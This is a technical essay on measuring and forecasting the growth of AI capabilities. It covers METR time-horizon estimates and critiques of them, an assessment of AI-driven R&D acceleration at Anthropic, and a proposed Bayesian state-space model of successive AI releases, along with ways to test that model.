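METR originally estimated that time horizons double every seven months, or grow a little over threefold a year. After METR revised the task suite in early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* (2026) put recent growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. Growth had not slowed by November. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is also about tenfold a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March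 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

### Why the longest horizons are hard to measure

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and that the best models were failing few of them. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours in March 2026, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 12 times the bottom, a difference of 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the pace METR now reports. In a dynamic linear model that measures capability in doublings, this estimate would need an observation variance V of nearly 0.9, which corresponds to a standard deviation slightly larger than three months of growth.

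In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives two reasons for the noise: the suite has few very long tasks, and METR more often has to guess how long these would take people. In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but after the Opus 4.6 result she thought this was much too low. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her prediction but comes from different tasks. At METR's pace, 12 hours would have grown to about 56 in eight months. Either the 12-hour figure was too high or a given horizon is harder to reach on the new tasks, so horizons from the two suites should not be plotted on one trend line.

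Choices in the analysis matter most for models near the end of the suite. METR's note shows this for Opus 4.6:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon of about 12 hours |
|---|---|
| Count every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | Falls to 9 hours |
| Leave out the publicly available tasks | Falls to 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Treat tasks longer than 8 hours as 8-hour tasks (recent models generally) | Falls by 10–15% |
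| Correct for noise in task lengths (frontier models generally) | Falls by perhaps 30%, with anything from 0% to 60% possible |

Surprisingly, better results on short tasks lower the 50% horizon in the first row. A few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures the curve is steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubles. The last row reflects a selection effect. The tasks with the longest recorded times tend to be ones whose times were overestimated, and models get credit for the extra hours when they succeed. Barry still thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than any of the modelling choices, most of which leave the results inside METR's wide intervals.

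METR's estimate of the doubling time is more robust than its estimates of the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler, allows for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts and tasks that nobody completed. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task took people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon would double and the doubling time would stay the same. An error has to vary with task length to change the doubling time. For example, ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger engineers, which the public data can't rule out. In that case, long tasks would look too short, and METR would be underestimating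 growth.

Open-ended work is a separate difficulty because nobody can mark it automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving on open-ended tasks too, though they usually match or beat skilled people only on the coding and optimization tasks. Doubling times for checkable tasks therefore don't measure the rate of progress in research as a whole.

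### Four growth curves and their forecasts

A straight line on METR's plot means exponential growth in the horizon. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Jonas Moss, February 2026) tests whether the data require that shape. Moss replaced the two stages with one Bayesian item response model. Each task's difficulty depends on how long it takes humans, but can differ from the average for tasks of that length. AI ability follows a chosen curve over release dates. Moss fitted four curves: a straight line, a quadratic that steepens, a power law that can bend either way, and an S-curve that levels off.

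The four differed by at most about 6 points on leave-one-out prediction, too little to choose between them, but their forecasts differed widely. The table gives the average predicted dates, with 95% credible intervals, for reaching 50% horizons of one month and 125 years. Some forecasters associate the 125-year horizon with fully automated coding.

| Growth in ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
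| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

Each interval assumes that its own curve is right. The interval for the 125-year date in the first row extends little more than a year in either direction, but changing the curve moves the average by two and a half years or gives no date at all. More attempts at the same tasks would do little to show which curve is right, because the curves give similar values for the past. Moss says that the choice depends on the forecaster's priors.

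Moss's straight-line fit gave a doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval from 3.7 to 5.1 months. METR's newer estimate of 3.6 months is just below that interval. This is mild evidence that the curve is steepening and clearer evidence against an early levelling off, though the change of tasks weakens both.

Moss also argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long, because hard tasks of a given length lower the success rate more than easy ones raise it. METR researchers replied that their curve already reflects the mix of easy and hard tasks because they fit it to all the tasks, and Moss withdrew the claim that METR's method describes only a task of average difficulty. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss had counted errors in the guessed task lengths as real differences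 in difficulty. Moss calculated that the proposed correction would delay the forecasts by no more than about a year.

### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's method treats each doubling of human time as the same increase in difficulty. Moss thought this was roughly right. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, examined it more closely in October 2026, using 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They modeled difficulty as a flexible curve that could only rise with human time. The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat from 2 to 30 minutes. On average, a task that takes a person 25 minutes was barely harder for AI models than one that takes 3 minutes.

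Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and both look like a year of progress at the current pace on METR's plot. Models with horizons of 4 and 15 minutes, for example, had similar success rates on tasks of every length.

Nguyen and Fithian tested the flexible curve against the straight line by predicting results for families of tasks they had left out of the fit. The curve did better on all 12 of their measures. Most of the gain came from GPT-4-era models, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The two methods nearly agree for the strongest models, so the finding changes estimates of past progress more than the latest ones. But no one has shown that difficulty keeps rising steadily for tasks longer than 30 hours, and another flat stretch there would make ordinary gains in capability look explosive.

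Repeated attempts at a task also add less information than METR's curve implies. If attempts were independent, a model would get the same result on every try at a task about 60% of the time. In fact, this happened 83% of the time. Eight attempts at one task therefore give much less information than one attempt at each of eight tasks, and a filter that treated them as equally informative would set V too low.

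Nguyen and Fithian's flexible model estimates both a new horizon and an ability on the item response scale for each release. Their most surprising result is that these abilities, once rescaled, matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the new horizons did. METR's plot may therefore be a good chart of ability with a misleading label on its vertical axis. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. Like the trend in Epoch AI's index, it doesn't depend on a state equation.

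### Has progress at Anthropic doubled?

On 5 November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR's staff had worked at the company from August to October, interviewing employees and reviewing internal data. The public part of the case rests on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and includes models that Anthropic had not released. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures:

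| Estimate | Growth since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

The second row matters more than the interval in the first. That interval, 1.5 to 2.8, rules out steady growth only if the analyst has made the right choices, and under some defensible choices the acceleration almost disappears. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure with all developers included. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been greater than its scores showed, which would mean 1.9 is probably too high. The other possibility is that 1.4 is probably too low because Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

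Readers can't settle this from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The missing evidence matters most for determining what caused the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cites no decisive evidence for AI's role.

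The exact ratio matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at AI-driven progress of twice the earlier rate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged from METR's report that the company had crossed it. Four days later Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, but it based this on the progress it expected. An interval from 1.5 to 2.8 includes 2, so the observed rate could be on either side of the threshold. Cotra, who had not seen the redacted evidence, also estimates how much faster researchers must be working. If overall progress has doubled, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before, since computing power contributes too. Cotra squares that figure because experiments also need computing power, which gives a four- to ninefold increase in effective labour but magnifies any error in the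 original ratio.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* had earlier found acceleration across the industry on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results. It found none on WeirdML V2, which models attempt without external tools. But that benchmark had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

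Industry-wide progress can also appear to accelerate when no developer has sped up. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) describes this effect in revenue. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so total revenue growth has risen towards tenfold as Anthropic's share has increased. Likewise, if a fast-improving developer overtakes a slower one, the line through the best models becomes steeper at that point. An analysis of one developer's release chain, like METR's main estimate, avoids this problem.

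### Letting the growth rate change

METR compares growth before and after October 2025, which requires a date for the change. Anyone who picks the date after looking at the scores will tend to pick the one that makes the change look largest. A local linear trend avoids the choice by making the growth rate a second hidden state:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + gₜ + wₜ, with wₜ drawn from N(0, W)

gₜ = gₜ₋₁ + zₜ, with zₜ drawn from N(0, Z)

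Here θ is capability, and g, its expected growth from one release to the next, replaces the constant drift. The new variance Z controls how readily g can change. If Z is zero, the model has constant drift again.

Suppose a developer releases a model every quarter, and capability has been growing by 14 index points a year, or 3.5 a quarter. Growth then doubles to 28 a year, and the next release scores 3.5 points above its forecast on a test with V = 4. The analyst's variance is 2 for the previous capability and 1 for quarterly growth, including the variance Z adds for a possible change in growth, and the two errors are uncorrelated. With W = 0, the forecast score has a variance of 2 + 1 + 4 = 7. Growth accounts for 1 of the 7, so the filter raises its estimate of growth by 3.5/7 = 0.5 points a quarter, which takes the annual rate from 14 to 16. With W = 4, the total variance is 11, and the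 annual rate rises only to 15.3.

The next table shows how many releases it would take to notice the doubling. It gives the standard error of the annual growth rate fitted only to releases on the new path, with an error standard deviation of 2 points for each release. It also gives the chance that the estimate will be significantly above 14, assuming the analyst knows the old rate, both variances and the date of the change.

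| Releases on the new path | Months covered | Standard error, W = 0 | Chance of detection | Standard error, W = 4 | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 5.7 | 70% | 8.0 | 42% |
| 4 | 9 | 3.6 | 97% | 5.9 | 66% |
| 5 | 12 | 2.5 | over 99% | 4.8 | 83% |
| 6 | 15 | 1.9 | over 99% | 4.1 | 93% |
| 7 | 18 | 1.5 | over 99% | 3.7 | 97% |

Process noise doubles the wait for a 97% chance of detection, from 9 months to 18. When capability moves in jumps, a run of large gains may be luck, and better tests can't show whether it is. With W = 4, the standard error of the estimated rate would be 4.6 points a year even if evaluators measured four releases perfectly, and only more releases would reduce it.

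Ignoring process noise leads to false alarms. If W is really 4 and growth has not changed, an analyst who fits a line to four releases and assumes W = 0 will report a significant acceleration 12% of the time, instead of the intended 2.5%.

Without process noise, the 95% interval for a true rate of 28 typically runs from 21 to 35 after four releases, or 1.5 to 2.5 times the old rate. METR's interval for Anthropic is similar but has a higher upper end. This is expected because the earlier rate is also uncertain, and dividing by a rate that might be low can produce a very large ratio.

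### A jump or a faster pace

A single large improvement can look like faster growth for some time. Suppose growth stays at 3.5 points a quarter, but one release brings an extra 7 points. That release and the next three would then score 10.5, 14, 17.5 and 21 points above the release before the jump. If growth had doubled instead, they would score 7, 14, 21 and 28 points above it. The two paths are equal at the second release and only 3.5 points apart at the third, which is less than two standard deviations of the error in one score. They differ clearly at the fourth, where the gap is 7 points.

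Anthropic's record raises the same question. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at the first of the large Mythos models, with no other change in pace. He argues that the internal models rule this out, since adding them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. But a jump combined with faster growth remains possible. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong redrew METR's chart and judged by eye, without a formal test, that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also matched the points quite well. This suggests that some of the 1.9 may be a one-time gain, which matters a good deal for extrapolating the trend.

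FFBS suits this problem because it samples the histories of capability and growth jointly. For each sampled trajectory, the analyst divides average growth after October 2025 by average growth before it. The share of trajectories with a ratio above 2 estimates the probability that the rate of progress has more than doubled, and it reflects uncertainty in both rates. The analyst can also count the trajectories in which one step accounts for most of the extra gain.

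The probability depends heavily on Z and W. A large Z makes every good release look like an acceleration, while a large W makes every acceleration look like a series of lucky jumps. A short chain provides barely enough data to estimate W, and now Z must be estimated from it too. Forecasts from a local linear trend also widen quickly. A standard error of 3.6 points a year in the growth rate alone adds about 7 points of uncertainty to a forecast two years ahead, and possible changes in growth add more. The wide forecasts reflect Moss's difficulty accurately, since they don't assume any one of the four curves, but they are little use to someone who needs a date.

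### Stable rankings and unstable rates

Two analysts can rank the releases in the same order but disagree about whether progress has sped up, because they use different scales. Suppose five half-yearly releases score 130, 137, 144, 151 and 158 on one scale, a steady gain of 14 points a year. A second scale counts every point above 144 twice, so the same releases score 130, 137, 144, 158 and 172, and growth doubles to 28 points a year halfway through. A local linear trend fitted to the second set of scores would show an acceleration, and FFBS would give it a high probability.

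The scores can't determine which scale is right, because an analyst could stretch the upper part of the scale, redraw every benchmark's curve to match, and get exactly the same predicted scores. Epoch AI's index has definite spacing only because the model requires each benchmark to follow a logistic curve. That convention is reasonable, and the curve fits fairly well, but nothing guarantees that a one-point gain near the top represents as much capability as a one-point gain near the bottom. Changing the zero or the unit of the whole scale wouldn't affect a ratio such as 1.9, but stretching the scale unevenly would.

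Gregory Lewis (2026) goes further in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*. He argues that benchmarks can show that one model is better than another but not by how much, so they cannot measure how fast AI is progressing or show whether progress is accelerating. On some tasks, such as making scientific breakthroughs, succeeding even occasionally would be transformative, and further improvement would matter much less. Time horizons partly address this objection because hours of human work have a meaning outside the test. But the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found shows that a tenfold increase in hours does not always represent the same increase in capability.

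The choice of benchmarks can also change the estimated growth rate without changing the models' ranking. Suppose developers tune their models to certain benchmarks a little more with each release, and this adds 2 points to the index every half-year. Without those benchmarks, the five releases would score 130, 135, 140, 145 and 150. The ranking would stay the same, but growth would fall from 14 points a year to 10. A high correlation between rankings is therefore no evidence that an estimated rate is sound. A better check is to refit the index without the suspect benchmarks and recalculate the growth rate separately for the periods before and after the supposed acceleration.

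## A full model for successive AI releases and how to test it

The model below is a proposal, since no published study appears to have used FFBS on AI releases. It combines parts of the earlier cases: random changes over time from the model of the justices, the handling of uneven time gaps from the reading programme, source offsets from the polls and the item response curve from Epoch AI's index.

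### Capability and drift

For each release chain, the state equation is:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + dΔₜ + wₜ, with wₜ drawn from N(0, WΔₜ)

d drawn from N(D, τ²) for each developer

Δₜ is the number of months since the previous release, and d is the developer's monthly drift. D is the average drift across developers, and τ measures how much drift varies among them.

The second line applies partial pooling, which pulls each developer's estimated drift towards the average, most strongly when the chain covers little time. Suppose developers average 14 index points a year with a standard deviation of 3, W is 1 per month, and one developer's chain has risen at 20 points a year. The estimated drift for that developer is 15.6 points a year if the chain covers six months and 17.6 if it covers two years. If capability were directly visible, the number of releases in that time would make no difference, because the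 best estimate of drift from the chain alone is the total gain divided by the total time.

The analyst has to decide which releases belong to a chain before looking at their scores. A suitable rule is to keep mainline numbered releases and leave out minor variants, as Epoch AI did for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in one version of its acceleration analysis. Two models released on the same day need separate chains, because a gap of zero months would force their capabilities to be equal.

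### Scores on the log-odds scale

The observation equation for one score is:

y = a(θ − b) + δ + v, with v drawn from N(0, V)

where y = ln(score / (1 − score)), a and b are the benchmark's slope and difficulty, and δ is the offset of the source that reported the score. One source serves as the reference, with δ = 0. If the analyst knows a, b and δ, the equation is linear in capability and FFBS applies. When a is unknown too, it multiplies another unknown, so the sampler has to alternate between capabilities and benchmarks.

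Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, offers slight evidence for using log-odds. Six AI systems had scores on both MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. A line fitted to predict MMLU-Pro scores from MMLU scores had a slope of 0.98 in log-odds, so the new test behaved roughly like the old one with a constant added to its difficulty. In raw percentages, the slope was 1.31. With only six systems, the interval for the log-odds slope runs from 0.79 to 1.16, and Costa points out that the tests differ in more than difficulty.

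With Epoch AI's noise formula and σ = 0.1, the variance V is 0.16 on the log-odds scale when the expected score is 50% and 0.84 when it is 95%. The proposal still gives each release a single capability value and skips missing scores, so it doesn't account for uneven skills or for selective publication of scores.

### One sweep of the sampler

A Gibbs sampler for this model repeats six steps:

1. **Trajectories.** Convert each score into a measurement of capability, b + (y − δ)/a, with variance V/a². Run FFBS on each chain separately.
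2. **Benchmarks.** For each benchmark, regress y − δ on the capabilities just drawn. Draw the line's slope and intercept from their normal posterior, keeping only positive slopes. The difficulty is minus the intercept divided by the slope.
3. **Sources.** Draw each source's offset from what remains of its scores after subtracting a(θ − b).
4. **Variances.** Draw V and W from inverse-gamma distributions, as in the four-release example, but divide each squared departure from the drift by Δₜ.
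5. **Drifts.** Draw each developer's d, then the average D and the variance τ².
6. **Scale.** Save the draw after converting it to index points.

For step 3, suppose a source has reported 12 scores that average 0.3 above the curve on the log-odds scale, with V = 0.16, and the prior for its offset is N(0, 0.04). The scores then have three times as much weight as the prior, and the sampler draws the offset from a normal distribution with mean 0.225 and standard deviation 0.1.

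The scale needs an anchor during sampling as well as at the end. The analyst can fix one benchmark's slope and difficulty, for instance at Epoch AI's values for ARC-AGI, and leave that benchmark out of step 2. Step 6 then rescales each saved draw the way Epoch AI does.

This sampler may move slowly because step 1 places the capabilities relative to the current difficulties, and step 2 places the difficulties relative to those capabilities. If both are five points too high for the newest releases and benchmarks, each sweep will correct only a little of the error.

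### Counting right answers

A score of 100% has infinite log-odds, and the normal approximation is poor for short tests. If we know that a release answered k of n questions correctly, we can model the count instead, which is better. If ψ is the log-odds of a correct answer, the probability of the count is proportional to e^(kψ)/(1 + e^ψ)ⁿ. This isn't a normal curve in ψ, so the Kalman filter doesn't apply.

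Polson, Scott and Windle (2012), in *Bayesian inference for logistic models using Polya-Gamma latent variables*, solved this by adding one auxiliary variable, ω, for each count. Their method rests on an identity:

e^(kψ)/(1 + e^ψ)ⁿ = 2⁻ⁿ × e^(κψ) × average of exp(−ωψ²/2), where κ = k − n/2

The average is over ω, a Pólya-Gamma variable, which is a weighted sum of infinitely many gamma variables. For any fixed ω, the right-hand side is a normal curve in ψ, so the filter can treat κ/ω as a measurement of ψ with variance 1/ω. After FFBS draws new capabilities, the sampler draws a new ω from a Pólya-Gamma distribution that depends on n and the current ψ. The result is exact once the sampler has averaged over ω.

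Suppose a release answers 36 of 50 questions correctly and the current ψ is 0.8. Then κ = 36 − 25 = 11, and ω averages 11.9. With ω at that value, the measurement is 11/11.9 = 0.93, close to the log-odds of 72%, which is 0.94, and its variance is 0.084. A perfect 50 out of 50 also gives a finite measurement, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a clipping limit, as Tim H found was necessary with Epoch AI's index. If ψ is 4, for example, then κ is 25, ω averages 6.0 and the measurement is about 4.1.

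The Polya-Gamma method needs only one hidden value, ω, for a whole benchmark score, while Martin and Quinn's method needs one for every vote. *Fast Bayesian inference for large occupancy data sets, using the Polya-Gamma scheme* (2021) describes the Polya-Gamma method as orders of magnitude more efficient than standard Metropolis-Hastings sampling, which proposes new values and accepts or rejects them.

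But counts can make the model far too confident. On a 1,000-question benchmark with an expected score of 50%, the variance from counting alone is 0.004 on the log-odds scale. The variance of real scores around the curve is about 0.16, or 40 times as large, because it also includes differences in test setups and developers' particular strengths. The analyst should therefore add a random term to ψ for each pairing of a release and a benchmark, like the day effect in the reading model. With that term, the exact treatment of counts matters mainly for short tests and scores near 0% or 100%.

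### FFBS compared with NUTS

An analyst could write the same equations in a package such as PyMC and use NUTS, the sampler behind Epoch AI's index, to draw all the unknowns jointly. The posterior would be the same, so the choice depends on speed and reliability.

*A Hybrid NUTS-Gibbs Sampler with State Space Marginalization* combines NUTS and FFBS for counts of successes. NUTS first updates the parameters, then FFBS draws the trajectories, and a last step draws the Pólya-Gamma variables ω. The steps follow this order because the trajectories must match the new parameters before the sampler updates ω.

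The study compared the methods by effective draws per second, where an effective draw carries as much information as one independent draw from the posterior. The table gives results for simulated data and the logistic curve.

| Simulated data | Faster method | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Shared dynamics, 20 people, 50 to 500 time points | Hybrid | 6.9 falling to 2.6 |
| Shared dynamics, 50 to 200 people, 50 time points | Hybrid | 10.2 rising to 16.6 |
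| Separate dynamics for each person, 20 people, 50 to 500 time points | NUTS | 1.1 rising to 2.0 |
| Separate dynamics, more people, 50 time points | Hybrid | 1.5 to 1.7 |
| Three hidden traits, nine counts, 20 people, 50 time points | Hybrid | 5.1 |

The hybrid did best with many people and relatively short series, which is encouraging for AI, where several developers have short chains. But even the smallest of these simulations had 1,000 hidden states, while eight chains of ten releases have only 80, which NUTS can handle on its own. The hybrid's 16.6-fold speedup cut a run from 14.4 minutes to 52 seconds. That hardly matters to someone who fits the model once a month, but it matters more in testing, where the analyst may refit the model hundreds of times.

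The hybrid failed badly on ordered categories, such as grades from 1 to 3, producing 5 effective draws while NUTS produced 2,265. It would have the same problem with benchmarks marked on a rubric.

NUTS is probably the better choice for a first version. It updates capabilities and difficulties together, which the plain Gibbs sampler can't do, and it works with any reasonable prior for W. Fitting the model again with the hybrid would help check the code, because the two results should agree. The forward filter is useful either way because it produces the forecasts needed to test the model.

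### How little a chain reveals about W

The change between two neighbouring scores mixes the real change in capability with two measurement errors. To estimate W, the analyst has to separate the real change from the errors using perhaps nine steps. The table shows the approximate standard error of W as a percentage of its true value. Each chain has ten evenly spaced releases, W is 4 per step, and the analyst knows the drift and V.

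| Measurement of each release | One chain | Five chains | Ten chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score with V = 4 | 96% | 43% | 30% |
| Four independent scores with V = 4 | 65% | 29% | 21% |
| Perfect | 47% | 21% | 15% |

With one chain and one score per release, the estimate of W would be 4, give or take 3.8, so a value close to zero would be hard to rule out. Adding developers helps more than adding benchmarks if the developers' progress is about equally erratic. These figures are optimistic, because in practice an analyst must also estimate the drift, V and the benchmark parameters, and releases scored on the same benchmarks share errors.

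Longer records don't always solve the problem. *A Hybrid NUTS-Gibbs Sampler with State Space Marginalization* also analysed daily reports of panic attacks from 41 patients. The attacks were rare, and the 95% interval for the standard deviation of the process noise ran from 0.53 to 1.47. For W, the upper limit is nearly eight times the lower. Four parallel runs of 8,000 rounds gave only 258 effective draws for the standard deviation.

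The analyst should plot the prior and posterior for W together. If they look the same, the data have added almost no information about how erratic progress is, and any conclusion that relies on W depends on the prior.

### Making room for jumps

A normal distribution makes very large changes almost impossible. If W is 4, a step 10 points away from the drift is five standard deviations out and should happen about once in 1.7 million steps. No analyst should be that sure that a new training method won't produce a step that large. A large W would allow such jumps but also make every ordinary step more uncertain.

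A Student's t distribution handles both cases better, because it resembles a normal distribution near the centre but has heavier tails. With four degrees of freedom and the same scale, a change at least as large happens about once in 130 steps. The state equation needs one more variable, qₜ:

wₜ drawn from N(0, WΔₜ/qₜ), with qₜ drawn from a gamma distribution with mean 1

A small qₜ gives step t a large variance. Given qₜ, the change is normal again and FFBS works as before. After drawing a trajectory, the sampler draws each qₜ from a gamma distribution with mean 5/(4 + wₜ²/(WΔₜ)). When WΔₜ = 4, an ordinary departure of 2 points gives a mean of 1, and the variance at that value stays at 4. For a departure of 10 points, the mean is 0.17, and the variance at that value is 23.

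If the previous estimate has variance 1, W = 4 and V = 4, a new score 3 points above the forecast raises the estimate by 1.7 points under the normal model and 1.8 under the heavy-tailed model. A score 12 points above the forecast raises it by 6.7 points under the normal model and about 10 under the heavy-tailed model. The heavy-tailed model treats most of a very large surprise as a real jump because its measurement errors are still normal. But a misconfigured test could also produce a 12-point error, and one score isn't enough to tell this from a breakthrough, so the analyst should get a second score from an independent setup before believing either estimate.

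Some kinds of change can't be rewritten as a normal distribution with a varying variance. Corenflos and Särkkä explain that approximating these with a Kalman filter gives biased answers. Their samplers use the approximation only to propose trajectories and then correct for the error.

### Forecasting releases before their scores arrive

Fitting the past well is weak evidence for the model, since Moss's four growth curves fitted METR's data about equally well but their forecasts differed by years. A better test is to forecast each new release from the data available on its release date. The analyst records the probability the forecast gave to the actual scores and averages the logarithms of those probabilities over many releases. This average, the log score, is low for forecasts that are wrong or needlessly vague.

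Keeping later information out of such a test is difficult. In Epoch AI's trend data, OpenAI's o1 has an index of 142.7 in December 2024, and o3 has 147.1 four months later. Adding four months of drift at 14 points a year to o1's index gives a close forecast of 147.3, but Epoch AI estimated that rate from data that include o3 and more than a year of later releases. Models without step-by-step reasoning improved by only 6 points a year. An analyst who used that rate would have forecast 144.6, below o3's 90% interval of 145.3 to 148.5. The index for o1 also depends partly on later models' scores.

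A fair test therefore needs dated copies of the scores, and the analyst must re-estimate every benchmark parameter from each copy. Costa recommends fixing the test protocol in advance and including periods when the benchmarks changed.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) offer a template for this kind of test in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They estimated the score that 98% of open-weight models should not exceed for a given amount of training compute, then fitted this limit to one period and tested it on the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the limit stayed within 2 percentage points of 98%. On hard mathematics, too many newer models exceeded it, which showed that the relationship between compute and the limit had changed. A very flexible curve fitted the training periods slightly better than a simple S-curve but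 was less well calibrated on the later ones. This is a good reason to be wary of adding features to a state-space model just because they improve the fit.

The model should be compared with simple baselines. One uses the static index and forecasts each new release as its predecessor's index plus the average past gain. Another fits a straight line through each developer's releases. Many published trends instead follow the best model at each date. *BRIDGE* (2026), for example, uses only AI models' results to estimate how long tasks take people, then selects the most able model in each two-month window. Such a trend forecasts the best model's capability at a given date, not that of the next release in a chain, so it would need adjusting to be a fair baseline.

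It can take many releases to show which model forecasts better. Suppose the state-space model's forecasts are typically wrong by 3 points and a competing model's by 3.5, both are well calibrated, and their errors have a correlation of 0.9. The average difference in log score would then take about 32 releases to reach two standard errors. Pooling releases from several developers could provide that many within a year or two, but releases that share benchmarks are not fully independent tests.

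### Hidden scores and simulated histories

The analyst can learn more quickly by hiding scores that already exist. Hiding one score at a time, as the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab did, is too easy a test. The analyst learns more by hiding every score for a release, every score from one source, or all but the first two scores a release received. Keeping only the first two scores tests whether using a predecessor improves the estimate for a release with few scores. The static index uses the same two scores, so any difference in accuracy comes from the assumptions about time.

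Simulations can test whether the estimated trajectories are right, which hidden scores can't do because nobody knows the true capability of real releases. The analyst draws artificial trajectories for the real release dates, generates scores only for the cells filled in the real table, and checks how often the 90% intervals contain the true values. Simulating from the model itself tests the code and shows how much the missing scores weaken the estimates. A harder set of simulations would include sudden jumps, developers that withhold low scores, and a benchmark that leaks into training data, none of which the model accounts for.

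Estimating the hidden state more accurately doesn't guarantee better forecasts. Ahmad's filter estimated the capabilities of simulated software organisations more accurately than a moving average did, but this made only a small difference to incident predictions. A capability model could likewise estimate past capabilities well and add little to a forecast of the next release.

### Results that would count against the model

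The analyst should write down what would count as failure before running the tests. The clearest failure would be a log score no better than the straight line's after 30 or 40 releases, because the state equation would then add complexity without improving forecasts. If the model also predicted hidden scores no better than the static index when a release had only two scores, there would be little reason to use it.

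Poor calibration would be a separate failure. Of 30 independent 90% intervals, about three should miss. If the intervals were well calibrated, seven or more would miss less than 3% of the time, so that many misses would suggest that W or V is too small or the tails are too light.

Several forecasts in a row that are too low would suggest that the drift has changed. If chains tend to return to their old path after a surprising release, the state equation should track what the developer can build and the capability of each release as separate quantities. The analyst could extend the model to fix either problem, but would have to test the new version on new releases.

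Smoothing may also hide real drops in capability. The analyst can collect cases where a release scored below its predecessor and an independent evaluator later tested both with the same setup. If the later tests usually show the same drop and the state-space model had usually smoothed it away, the model's W is too small for AI.

### Choosing the next evaluation

The forecast for a new release can guide the choice of what to test first. A question tells the analyst most about a release that has about an even chance of answering it. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* expresses this with Fisher information, a measure of how precisely an answer locates ability:

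information = a² × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the probability of a correct answer. The information peaks at a²/4, when ability equals difficulty. The method selects the most informative question, updates the ability estimate from the answer, and repeats. The study tested this on saved checkpoints from the training of six language models, after calibrating the questions on 102 other models. On MMLU, it ranked checkpoints more accurately and with less noise than random selection did, using fifty times fewer questions. The better accuracy came from the latent ability scale, and the lower noise came from choosing questions adaptively.

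The study chose questions within a benchmark rather than benchmarks for a release. A single scale for all six benchmarks worked less well than separate scales. The same reasoning applies to choosing benchmarks, but uncertainty about a new benchmark's difficulty becomes important. In the next table, the filter forecasts a release's capability at 165 with a variance of 9. The steep benchmarks have a slope of 0.21, the shallow one has a slope of 0.08, and σ is 0.1 for all.

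| Benchmark for the new release | Expected score | V, index points | Variance after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep, difficulty 145 | 99% | 62 | 7.9 |
| Shallow, difficulty 150 | 77% | 35 | 7.2 |
| Steep, difficulty 165 | 50% | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Steep, difficulty 165 but uncertain by 5 points | 50% | 28.6 | 6.8 |
| The same, after one older release has taken it | 50% | 10.9 | 4.9 |

The old, nearly saturated benchmark barely reduces the uncertainty. A well-matched new benchmark reduces it by more than two-thirds, but only if the analyst knows its difficulty. If the difficulty is uncertain by 5 points, the new benchmark is hardly better than the old one. Running it on one older release, 10 points weaker and already measured to within a point, recovers much of the lost precision. That run also improves the estimate for every later release tested on the benchmark.

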